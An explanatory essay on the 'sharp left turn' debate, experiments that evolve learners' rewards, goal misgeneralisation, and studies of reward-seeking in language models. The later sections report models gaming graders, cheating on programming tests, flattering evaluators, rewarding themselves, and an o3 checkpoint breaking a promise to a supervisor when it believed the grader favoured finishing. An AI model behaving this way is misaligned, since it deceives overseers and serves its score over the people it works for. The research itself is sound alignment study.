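Pope accepts that a process like evolution would produce learners whose goals differ from fitness, but denies that AI training is such a process. Pope is responding to the idea of a "sharp left turn", Soares's term for a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its earlier good behaviour doesn't survive. In the usual comparison, humans went through such a jump when they developed technology and stopped serving reproduction.

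In Pope's argument, a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Nearly all of that learning is lost when the person dies, but human culture passes some of it on. Pope calculates that if one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, the sudden rise of human abilities doesn't require a sudden improvement in the brain.

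This calculation treats one brain update as equal to one evolutionary step. Pope thinks a brain update probably gathers more information, but nobody has measured the two in the same units. Even if the calculation overstates culture's relative speed by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be 100 times as fast as evolution.

Pope's next premise is that AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. They don't let millions of models learn for billions of steps, delete them, and make one small change to the design. They do train each new leading model from scratch, but each uses several times as much computation as the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one, so recovering their learning would add little.

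Pope argues that to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, a developer would have to create an obvious inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation power as the outer loop, and leave it unsupervised. Pope doubts that researchers would find it worthwhile to give the inner learner even a few orders of magnitude more than the outer loop. Model-agnostic meta-learning used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer one, and later work performed about as well with almost no inner-loop computation.

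Some population methods fit this description better than Pope allows. AmoebaNet used almost all its computing time to train networks and very little to choose parents. But each of its networks trained only briefly. The 2017 image classifiers trained for 25,600 steps between creation and scoring, about 47,000 times fewer than Pope's figure for a person, and the translation networks trained for 2,000 steps between rounds, 600,000 times fewer. Both step counts are limited because a developer who can pay for billions of steps usually gets more from one large model than from a population.

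Pope also argues that contraception is a poor example of a trained system misbehaving in an unfamiliar situation, because people today are new learners whose brains learned from different experiences, not Pleistocene people who have moved to a new place. The case resembles two training runs on different data, which naturally give different results. Pope calls the difference between human values and fitness an easily predicted consequence of having two levels of learning. This weakens the comparison between evolution and ordinary training but strengthens it for any method with two levels.

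### Replies about evidence and culture

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz sees no reason why the inner learner must be deliberate, obvious or billions of times stronger, as long as it is better at the tasks that matter. It also need not be free of all supervision. Selection has always partly restrained culture, for example by limiting the size of celibate religious communities, but this restraint has weakened as culture has sped up. If a person's goals depend on the data and conditions of learning, Mowshowitz does not see why that should reassure anyone, since developers constantly change both.

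Pope responded that the three requirements apply only to misalignment that arises by the same mechanism as in humans, and that other causes of misaligned AI need separate arguments. Pope also found it obvious that a system's goals come from its training, because they have nowhere else to come from.

They also disagree about whether the human outcome is evidence about AI. Mowshowitz says that if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, everyone would have become more optimistic about AI, so the actual outcome must be grounds for some pessimism. Pope replies that the two levels of evolution made the human outcome almost certain, whether or not other learning systems have a general tendency towards it. Mowshowitz is right that the outcome is some evidence if it could have been different, but that evidence may be very weak. If evolution would have produced divergent goals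 95% of the time even without a general tendency, observing them raises the odds of such a tendency by only about 5%.

Kulveit questions Pope's account of culture. Animals already pass on information outside their genes, through teaching, imitation, hormones and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which could support a lot of imitation. If passing on more learning was so valuable, it is surprising that other species didn't evolve to do it. Kulveit suggests that culture may have begun a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread and changed by themselves. The decisive step might have been a small discovery, comparable to a 128-bit spell that gives its user a 50% advantage, rather than an increase in how much each generation could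 pass on to the next.

A possible answer is that the older channels had reached their limit. If parents can pass on only a fixed amount, each generation gets the same advantage as the last, whereas human culture can keep growing. That would explain the difference between humans and other animals, but not what removed the limit. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025), a review of the debate, concludes from Kulveit that researchers who disagree about the human case should be cautious about its implications for AI.

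Byrnes thinks Pope explains how people transmit ideas but neglects how they judge them and accumulate the good ones. Evolution and science both generate variations, select the better ones, and build on the results without limit. For example, mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data. An AI system that could do the same in any field might change its own circumstances as quickly as people changed theirs. This would meet the condition about rapid change without any of the waste in Pope's account.

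### The AI industry as an outer loop

Byrnes also described how AI development could meet Pope's three requirements. The whole industry would be the outer loop, and each company's training run would be an inner learner. The training objective often leaves out human values, for example when a model is trained only to predict text. The approaches that do best on benchmarks attract funding and imitators. Some developers may not test a model thoroughly until after training. Cannell likewise treats the technology economy and AI research together as the optimiser.

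Pope answered that a developer is unlikely to suddenly get between 100,000 and a billion times as much computation as every earlier developer, which is the kind of jump culture gave humans. Pope also argued that people would not want an AI system to pursue the industry's version of "fitness", such as good benchmark results or more funding. Byrnes replied that a better algorithm could bring new abilities without such a jump in computation. Pope agreed that this was more likely, but said it would happen by a different mechanism from the human one.

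The industry meets some of the five conditions well. Its heritable description is a training recipe that includes the reward, so the recipe can shape internal reward more freely than the other machine loops can. Models learn a great deal during training, and customers judge only the finished product. Models also change the world in which people use them.

Competition among AI developers applies little selection. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018 and GPT-4 in March 2023, only three numbered steps in almost five years. A much more generous estimate, with a new generation every three months from June 2018 to December 2026 and 50 developers competing in each, gives 34 generations. If all developers copied a single winner every time, each generation would apply 5.6 bits of selection, for a total of about 190. If they copied the better half, the total would be 34 bits. The search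 that produced AmoebaNet applied about 130 bits to design the wiring of two small modules.

These totals are rough. Developers combine techniques from many sources, much as sexual reproduction combines genes, so selection can act on several techniques at once. They also test many recipes internally before they release anything. But researchers usually choose techniques after analysing how they work, so the variation is not random. Competition among developers can spread a reward or training method that somebody designed, but it has had far too few rounds to build a complicated drive from random changes. If a commercial model had goals that differed from its score, its training would be a much more likely cause than selection in the market.

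### Long chains of reasoning

The newest candidate for an inner loop is reasoning within a single model. Many language models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning may reward only the final answer. Within a chain, a model can try an approach, detect an error, and switch to another approach. A commenter on Pope's essay suggested that very long chains come close to meeting the three requirements.

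*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes this in terms of "slack", meaning how much an inner learner can do before the outer process corrects it. Evolution left animals an immense amount of slack because it gave them feedback only through their offspring, whereas human feedback on every answer leaves little. The amount of unsupervised computation between rewards might serve as a measure of slack, but there is no standard measure yet.

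By that measure, long reasoning does add slack. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in the supplement to their book that Llama 3.1 405B, a 126-layer language model from 2024, can carry out about 500 sequential steps per token. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A chain of 100,000 tokens would allow up to 50 million sequential steps before any reward. But if each token counts as one update to what the model has worked out, the chain contains only 100,000 updates, about 1/12,000 of Pope's figure for a human life.

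Training also differs from natural selection in kind. Another commenter pointed out that training can adjust a model according to the contents of its reasoning, whereas natural selection can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. Reinforcement learning typically makes every token in a successful chain of reasoning more likely, including those that didn't help, so it changes the reasoning itself. Unlike a newborn animal, a model also begins each chain with everything it learned from human writing.

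What a model works out during a chain of reasoning is lost when the chain ends, unless training preserves it. The model's weights stay fixed during the chain, and the closest thing it has to an internal reward is its own judgement of whether it is making progress. That judgement could come to differ from the score, for example if the model learned to be satisfied with arguments that only looked complete. The outer process would still be gradient descent on one set of weights. A population method could add a third level by selecting among several such models, but at the scale researchers have tried, gradient descent would shape the models more than selection would.

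## Experiments in which an outer loop evolved a learner's reward

A few experiments have used selection to shape a learner's internal reward. Their outer loops are small and the rewards they can express are simple, but they still regularly favour rewards that differ from fitness. This is because a learner with limited time or memory often reaches higher fitness by pursuing something other than fitness directly.

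### Inherited likes and dislikes

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world of 100 × 100 squares with plants to eat, trees for shelter, walls and predators. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. One chose its actions and could learn. The other, the evaluation network, rated the agent's situation based on what it sensed, and stayed fixed for life. When the rating rose, the agent became more likely to repeat what it had just done. The outer loop selected agents without an explicit fitness function. Those that found enough food and avoided predators reproduced, and mutation altered both networks in their offspring.

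The evaluation network could rate anything the agent sensed as good, including predators, so only selection kept it useful. Populations that combined learning with evolution did better than those with only one of them.

Ackley and Littman also followed one successful population far beyond the planned end of the experiment and compared how fast different genes changed. At first, the genes that made agents value plants changed slowly, a sign that selection was preserving them. Later, selection preserved these genes less strongly than the genes that made agents approach plants from birth. Once an instinct produces a behavior, selection acts only weakly on the matching reward, which can then drift away from fitness even if the world stays the same.

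In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) simulated populations in which each agent judged its own actions. They argued that learning can help an animal only if the animal is born with some way of telling good results from bad, such as pain when something damages its body. They also argued that this "motivation system" must evolve together with the behaviour it judges. For example, a liking for the taste of nuts is of little use to an animal that can't yet open them.

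### The best reward for a limited learner

The clearest measurements come from Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They defined the best reward r* as the one that gives a learner the highest expected fitness over its life:

r* = arg max E[F(h)], taken over all rewards r that the learner could have.

Here h is everything that happens to a learner with reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is its fitness. Fitness itself is one of the possible rewards, so the best reward can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly. If another reward does better, selection will favour it.

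In the first experiment, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals in 10,000 steps. The reward could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed, but not on where the agent was.

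Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards and averaged each one's results over 200 environments, for a total of 10.8 million simulated lives per setting of the learning algorithm. They chose the best reward in a single step, without parents or mutations. By the measure used for the other loops, picking the best of 54,000 applies at most 15.7 bits of selection.

The winning reward gave 0.3 or 0.7 points for a meal, depending on whether the other box was open, and 0.1 or 0.2 points for opening a box while hungry. The best reward based on fitness alone gave 0.7 for any meal and slightly less than zero for everything else. Agents with that reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Agents with the winning reward ran back and forth between the boxes. They got more food this way because the trip usually took less time than the ten steps a box stayed open on average.

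In a second version of the experiment, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward again made opening a box preferable to doing nothing, though by a smaller margin. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives playing with empty boxes, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

Some of the 54,000 rewards made agents open boxes more often than the winning reward did, and these agents ate fewer meals. A reward for opening boxes can therefore be too strong as well as too weak, and selection among rewards finds the balance that suits the conditions in which it takes place.

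The second experiment produced a much larger departure from fitness. An agent searched for worms in three dead-end corridors on a 3 × 3 grid. When it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other corridors, and the agent could not see it until it got there. The agent also did not remember which corridors it had already checked. Its reward was a weighted sum of two parts:

r = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

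where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is a reward for novelty. It is zero for repeating an action at once and 0.9 for an action last taken ten steps ago.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
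| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its lifetime. It got stuck because it kept predicting food where it had eaten before. An agent that moved at random ate 56 times as many worms. The agent with the best reward function ate 376 times as many, even though that function gave six times as much reward for repeating an action last taken ten steps earlier as for eating a worm.

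The best reward only partly makes up for the agent's poor memory. Judging by the layout of the corridors, an agent that remembered where it had just looked could find a worm about every nine steps, or more than 1,100 in a lifetime. Such an agent would have needed a reward only for eating. Singh and colleagues make the same point about the boxes: an agent rewarded only for fitness would eventually learn the behaviour with the highest fitness if it had a long enough life, a good learning algorithm and a full view of the world. They cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that people who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible. Because people lack that understanding, they leave more descendants by wanting food and sex.

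The reward for novelty never fades and it changes which behaviour is best, so the agent keeps exploring for life. This makes it different from a shaping reward, which is a hint that researchers add to help an agent towards its real goal. Shaping rewards speed up learning without changing which behaviour earns the most, and their influence fades as the agent learns.

### Rewards inside population-based training

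In the 2017 Atari runs, the outer loop could change the weight on the agents' intrinsic reward, but not what earned that reward. Each network had two parts, a "manager" that set short-term goals and a "worker" that received the intrinsic reward for pursuing them, in addition to points in the game.

Jaderberg and colleagues drew the starting weights from between 0.25 and 1 because they had found values near zero rarely worked. They had therefore decided before selection began that the learners' reward should differ noticeably from the score. The outer loop could only adjust the size of the difference, in populations of 10 to 80 networks. It tuned two other settings at the same time, so the higher scores in these runs don't show how much the reward weight contributed.

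In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. An agent that learns only from winning or losing gets a single signal at the end of a match and can't easily tell which of its thousands of actions mattered. Jaderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, therefore gave each agent its own internal reward, which assigned weights to game events such as capturing a flag. A population of 30 agents trained on these rewards, while the outer loop selected them for winning.

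An agent's reward could thus evolve to favor tagging opponents over winning, provided that the agent still won, but it could not evolve to include anything outside the list of events. The trained agents won more often than strong human players, as teammates and as opponents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that people also rated them as more collaborative than human participants. These results come from the whole system, which included a new kind of memory and a varied set of opponents as well as the evolved rewards.

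The number of agents limits how finely such a loop can set the weights. Choosing among 30 agents applies at most 4.9 bits of selection per round, shared among all the event weights and the other settings. That may be enough to weight capturing a flag above picking one up, but it is much too little to build a complicated motive.

### Evolving concern for others

In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang and colleagues (2018) evolved players' internal rewards in games where each player gains by leaving the work to others. A player's internal reward was its own score plus an extra term that could depend on how the other players were doing.

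A small example shows why concern for others is hard to evolve. Suppose five players can each contribute 1 point, which gives every player, including the contributor, half a point. If everyone contributes, each gains 1.5 points. But whatever the others do, a player scores half a point more by not contributing. If the outer loop mixes players at random and selects on individual scores, it will remove the motive to contribute. If it groups helpers with helpers, they earn 1.5 points each, players in the selfish groups earn nothing, and the motive spreads.

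As Wang and colleagues note, evolutionary theory also predicts that evolving individual motives in a randomly mixed population will not produce altruism. Grouping similar players together solves the problem only if the program can identify which players are cooperative, and most such games provide no reliable signal of that. When Wang and colleagues also let players share an evolved reward network, which the outer loop judged by the whole group's score, cooperation evolved even with random mixing.

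Selection acted on the group's score, so one would expect concern for others to evolve. It looks like a divergence from fitness if fitness is taken to be one player's score. Measuring how far an evolved reward departs from fitness therefore requires correctly identifying what the outer loop selects for, which is difficult in nature and easy in a program.

### Rewards written by language models

Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for a simulated robot as computer code, 16 at a time. A separate program trained a controller on each reward and measured how well it did the task. Eureka then gave GPT-4 the best reward and its results, and GPT-4 wrote 16 more. Five rounds make 80 candidates, compared with 54,000 in the experiment with boxes. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on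 83% of 29 tasks.

Like the earlier experiments, Eureka has an outer loop, a fitness score and a reward that can be altered. But its variations, like AlphaEvolve's, are informed guesses, so a good reward may owe more to GPT-4's training data than to five rounds of selection. The controllers also learn only the movements for one task, and have no wider environment in which to find new ways of pursuing the reward.

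*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed the outside score. A model with 2 billion weights answered questions, mostly about itself, and rated each answer from 0 to 9 without any criteria, which served as the reward in training. Zhong repeated this 60 times, with 38,400 answers in each run.

All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but the resulting models behaved differently. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, one described itself as the guardian angel of China, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to tell itself that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. No run replaced another, so there was no outer loop, and no fitness from which the rewards could diverge. The experiment illustrates on a small scale how much a learner's reward can change when no selection acts on it. Zhong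 describes it as a toy project and notes that many of the models had learned to answer "yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims about feelings hard to interpret.

### When a useful reward becomes harmful

In the experiments with boxes and worms, rewards that differed from fitness helped learners achieve higher fitness. But when circumstances change, a reward that used to help can begin to do harm, as with sugar. An experimenter could test for this by evolving a reward in one world, giving it to new learners in an altered world, and comparing them with learners rewarded for fitness alone.

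The worm experiment could easily be extended in this way by making each new worm appear where the agent ate the last one. An agent rewarded only for eating would stay there and eat a worm at every step, up to several thousand in its life. An agent with the evolved reward would get 0.147 points for another bite and about 0.89 for an action it had last taken ten steps ago, because repeating an action earns nothing for novelty. It would keep leaving its food to explore, so the evolved reward, which increased fitness 376-fold in the original experiment, would reduce fitness in this one.

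That is a prediction from the formula. Singh and colleagues scored each reward in the same kind of world they had selected it for. In one version, food appeared halfway through life, but this change was the same for every agent, so selection could favour rewards that prepared agents for it. The Atari experiments also used the same game for selection and final scoring.

The Capture the Flag agents faced more variety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that training with varied teammates on random maps helped their skills carry over to different maps, teammates and numbers of players. This is evidence about their trained behaviour more than about their evolved rewards, because once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the internal reward no longer affects what the agent does. Animals keep learning from their rewards throughout life. An evolved reward could mislead a machine-learning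 model in the same way only if the model kept training on it in the new conditions.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, was concerned that fixed rewards limit how well agents can adapt when their world changes. Bailey simulated a population of agents in a simplified ecosystem, where their rewards kept changing as they learned. The agents gave up a behaviour that had been rewarding at first but harmed their survival, and they responded appropriately to new objects. They could correct the harmful reward because they could revise their rewards during life, which people can't do with a taste for sugar.

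The evidence is therefore stronger for the first step than for the second. Several experiments show or depend on the fact that a reward other than fitness can raise the fitness of a limited learner. The claim that such a reward, produced by selection, will later harm fitness in new conditions still rests mainly on evidence from animals. Nothing in the machine experiments suggests that this harm would not occur, and the worm example indicates that it could occur with a reward of just two numbers.

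### Unintended goals from gradient descent alone

A model can learn the wrong goal without an outer loop. In an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent got a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still run and jump skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

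In the coin experiment, the reward was correct throughout, and there was no population of agents or selection among them. In the worm experiment, by contrast, the reward itself departed from fitness, and the agent pursued it faithfully. Unlike most of the evolved-reward experiments, the coin experiment also changed the conditions, and the learned goal harmed performance after the change.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the coin example to introduce a more recent problem. A language model whose answers are scored by an automatic grader may learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that cares about the developers' wishes. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

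Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbook pages. One copy learned that graders reward finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Stating these preferences in a prompt would have worked less well, because a capable model may suspect a test. The researchers then gave both copies the same task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish the task without it.

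The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

| Saved version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
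| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. The same trend appeared in the average of 14 tests on harmless matters of coding style. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users or developers, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the model had just become more obedient in general.

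To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also measured models whose tendencies they already knew. A model trained to cheat on programming tests shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Three other models, each trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, followed the intended authority most closely on short programming tasks.

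In one respect, this is the opposite of what happened in human evolution, because the late version of o3 had moved closer to pursuing the score itself. A language model's training data includes text about graders, and the model can often predict what one will reward, so its score is a much easier target than fitness is for an animal. A model that pursues its score has goals that match what training selected for but differ from what the developers intended.

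The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. The failed replication is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

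### Selection within a single model

Reinforcement learning resembles selection even when there is only one model. In a typical method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The "population" is the set of answers the model might give, and a trait of those answers, such as politeness or length, can become more or less common.

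*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. If answers keep their traits from one step to the next, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z),

where z measures the trait, z̄ is its average, and w is relative fitness, the factor by which an answer becomes more likely. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. Suppose that half of the answers contain an apology, and that training makes those answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.05, so the share with apologies rises from 50% to 55%.

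The equation contains no term for why a trait is correlated with high reward. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a table of probabilities for 16 possible answers to each of 512 questions. The reward depended only on the quality of an answer, but they also defined other traits that were correlated with quality. Traits with a positive correlation became more common, and those with a negative correlation became rarer. The researchers then tested the equation on small language models.

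Geneticists call it "hitchhiking" when DNA spreads because it lies next to a useful mutation. The agent that ran to the right learned to do so in much the same way, because moving right coincided with finding the coin. Gradient descent thus favours behaviour that accompanies reward in training.

Variety in training can break these accidental links. If the coin is in a different place in each level, running to the right no longer reliably reaches it. But variety may also favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare habits that help in one kind of task with reasoning about reward, which helps in all of them. If training spreads 1,000 updates evenly over 10 kinds of task, each task-specific habit is strengthened 100 times and the general strategy up to 1,000 times. With 100 kinds of task, each habit is strengthened only 10 times. The general strategy can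 therefore become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments. The effect on a given model depends on which strategies it already tries, since training can't strengthen a strategy that the model never tries.

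These results show that, without an outer loop, a single model trained by gradient descent can acquire a goal its developers did not intend. Selection among the model's possible answers is enough to spread traits that were not part of the reward. An outer loop is needed only to reproduce what happened in animals more specifically, where selection built the reward from which each individual then learned. In ordinary training, people write the reward or train another model to provide it.

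Adding a population also wouldn't necessarily remove an unintended goal. As in the maze where every door is red, an outer loop can't distinguish a model whose goal is its grader's approval from one whose goal is to help while both earn the same score.
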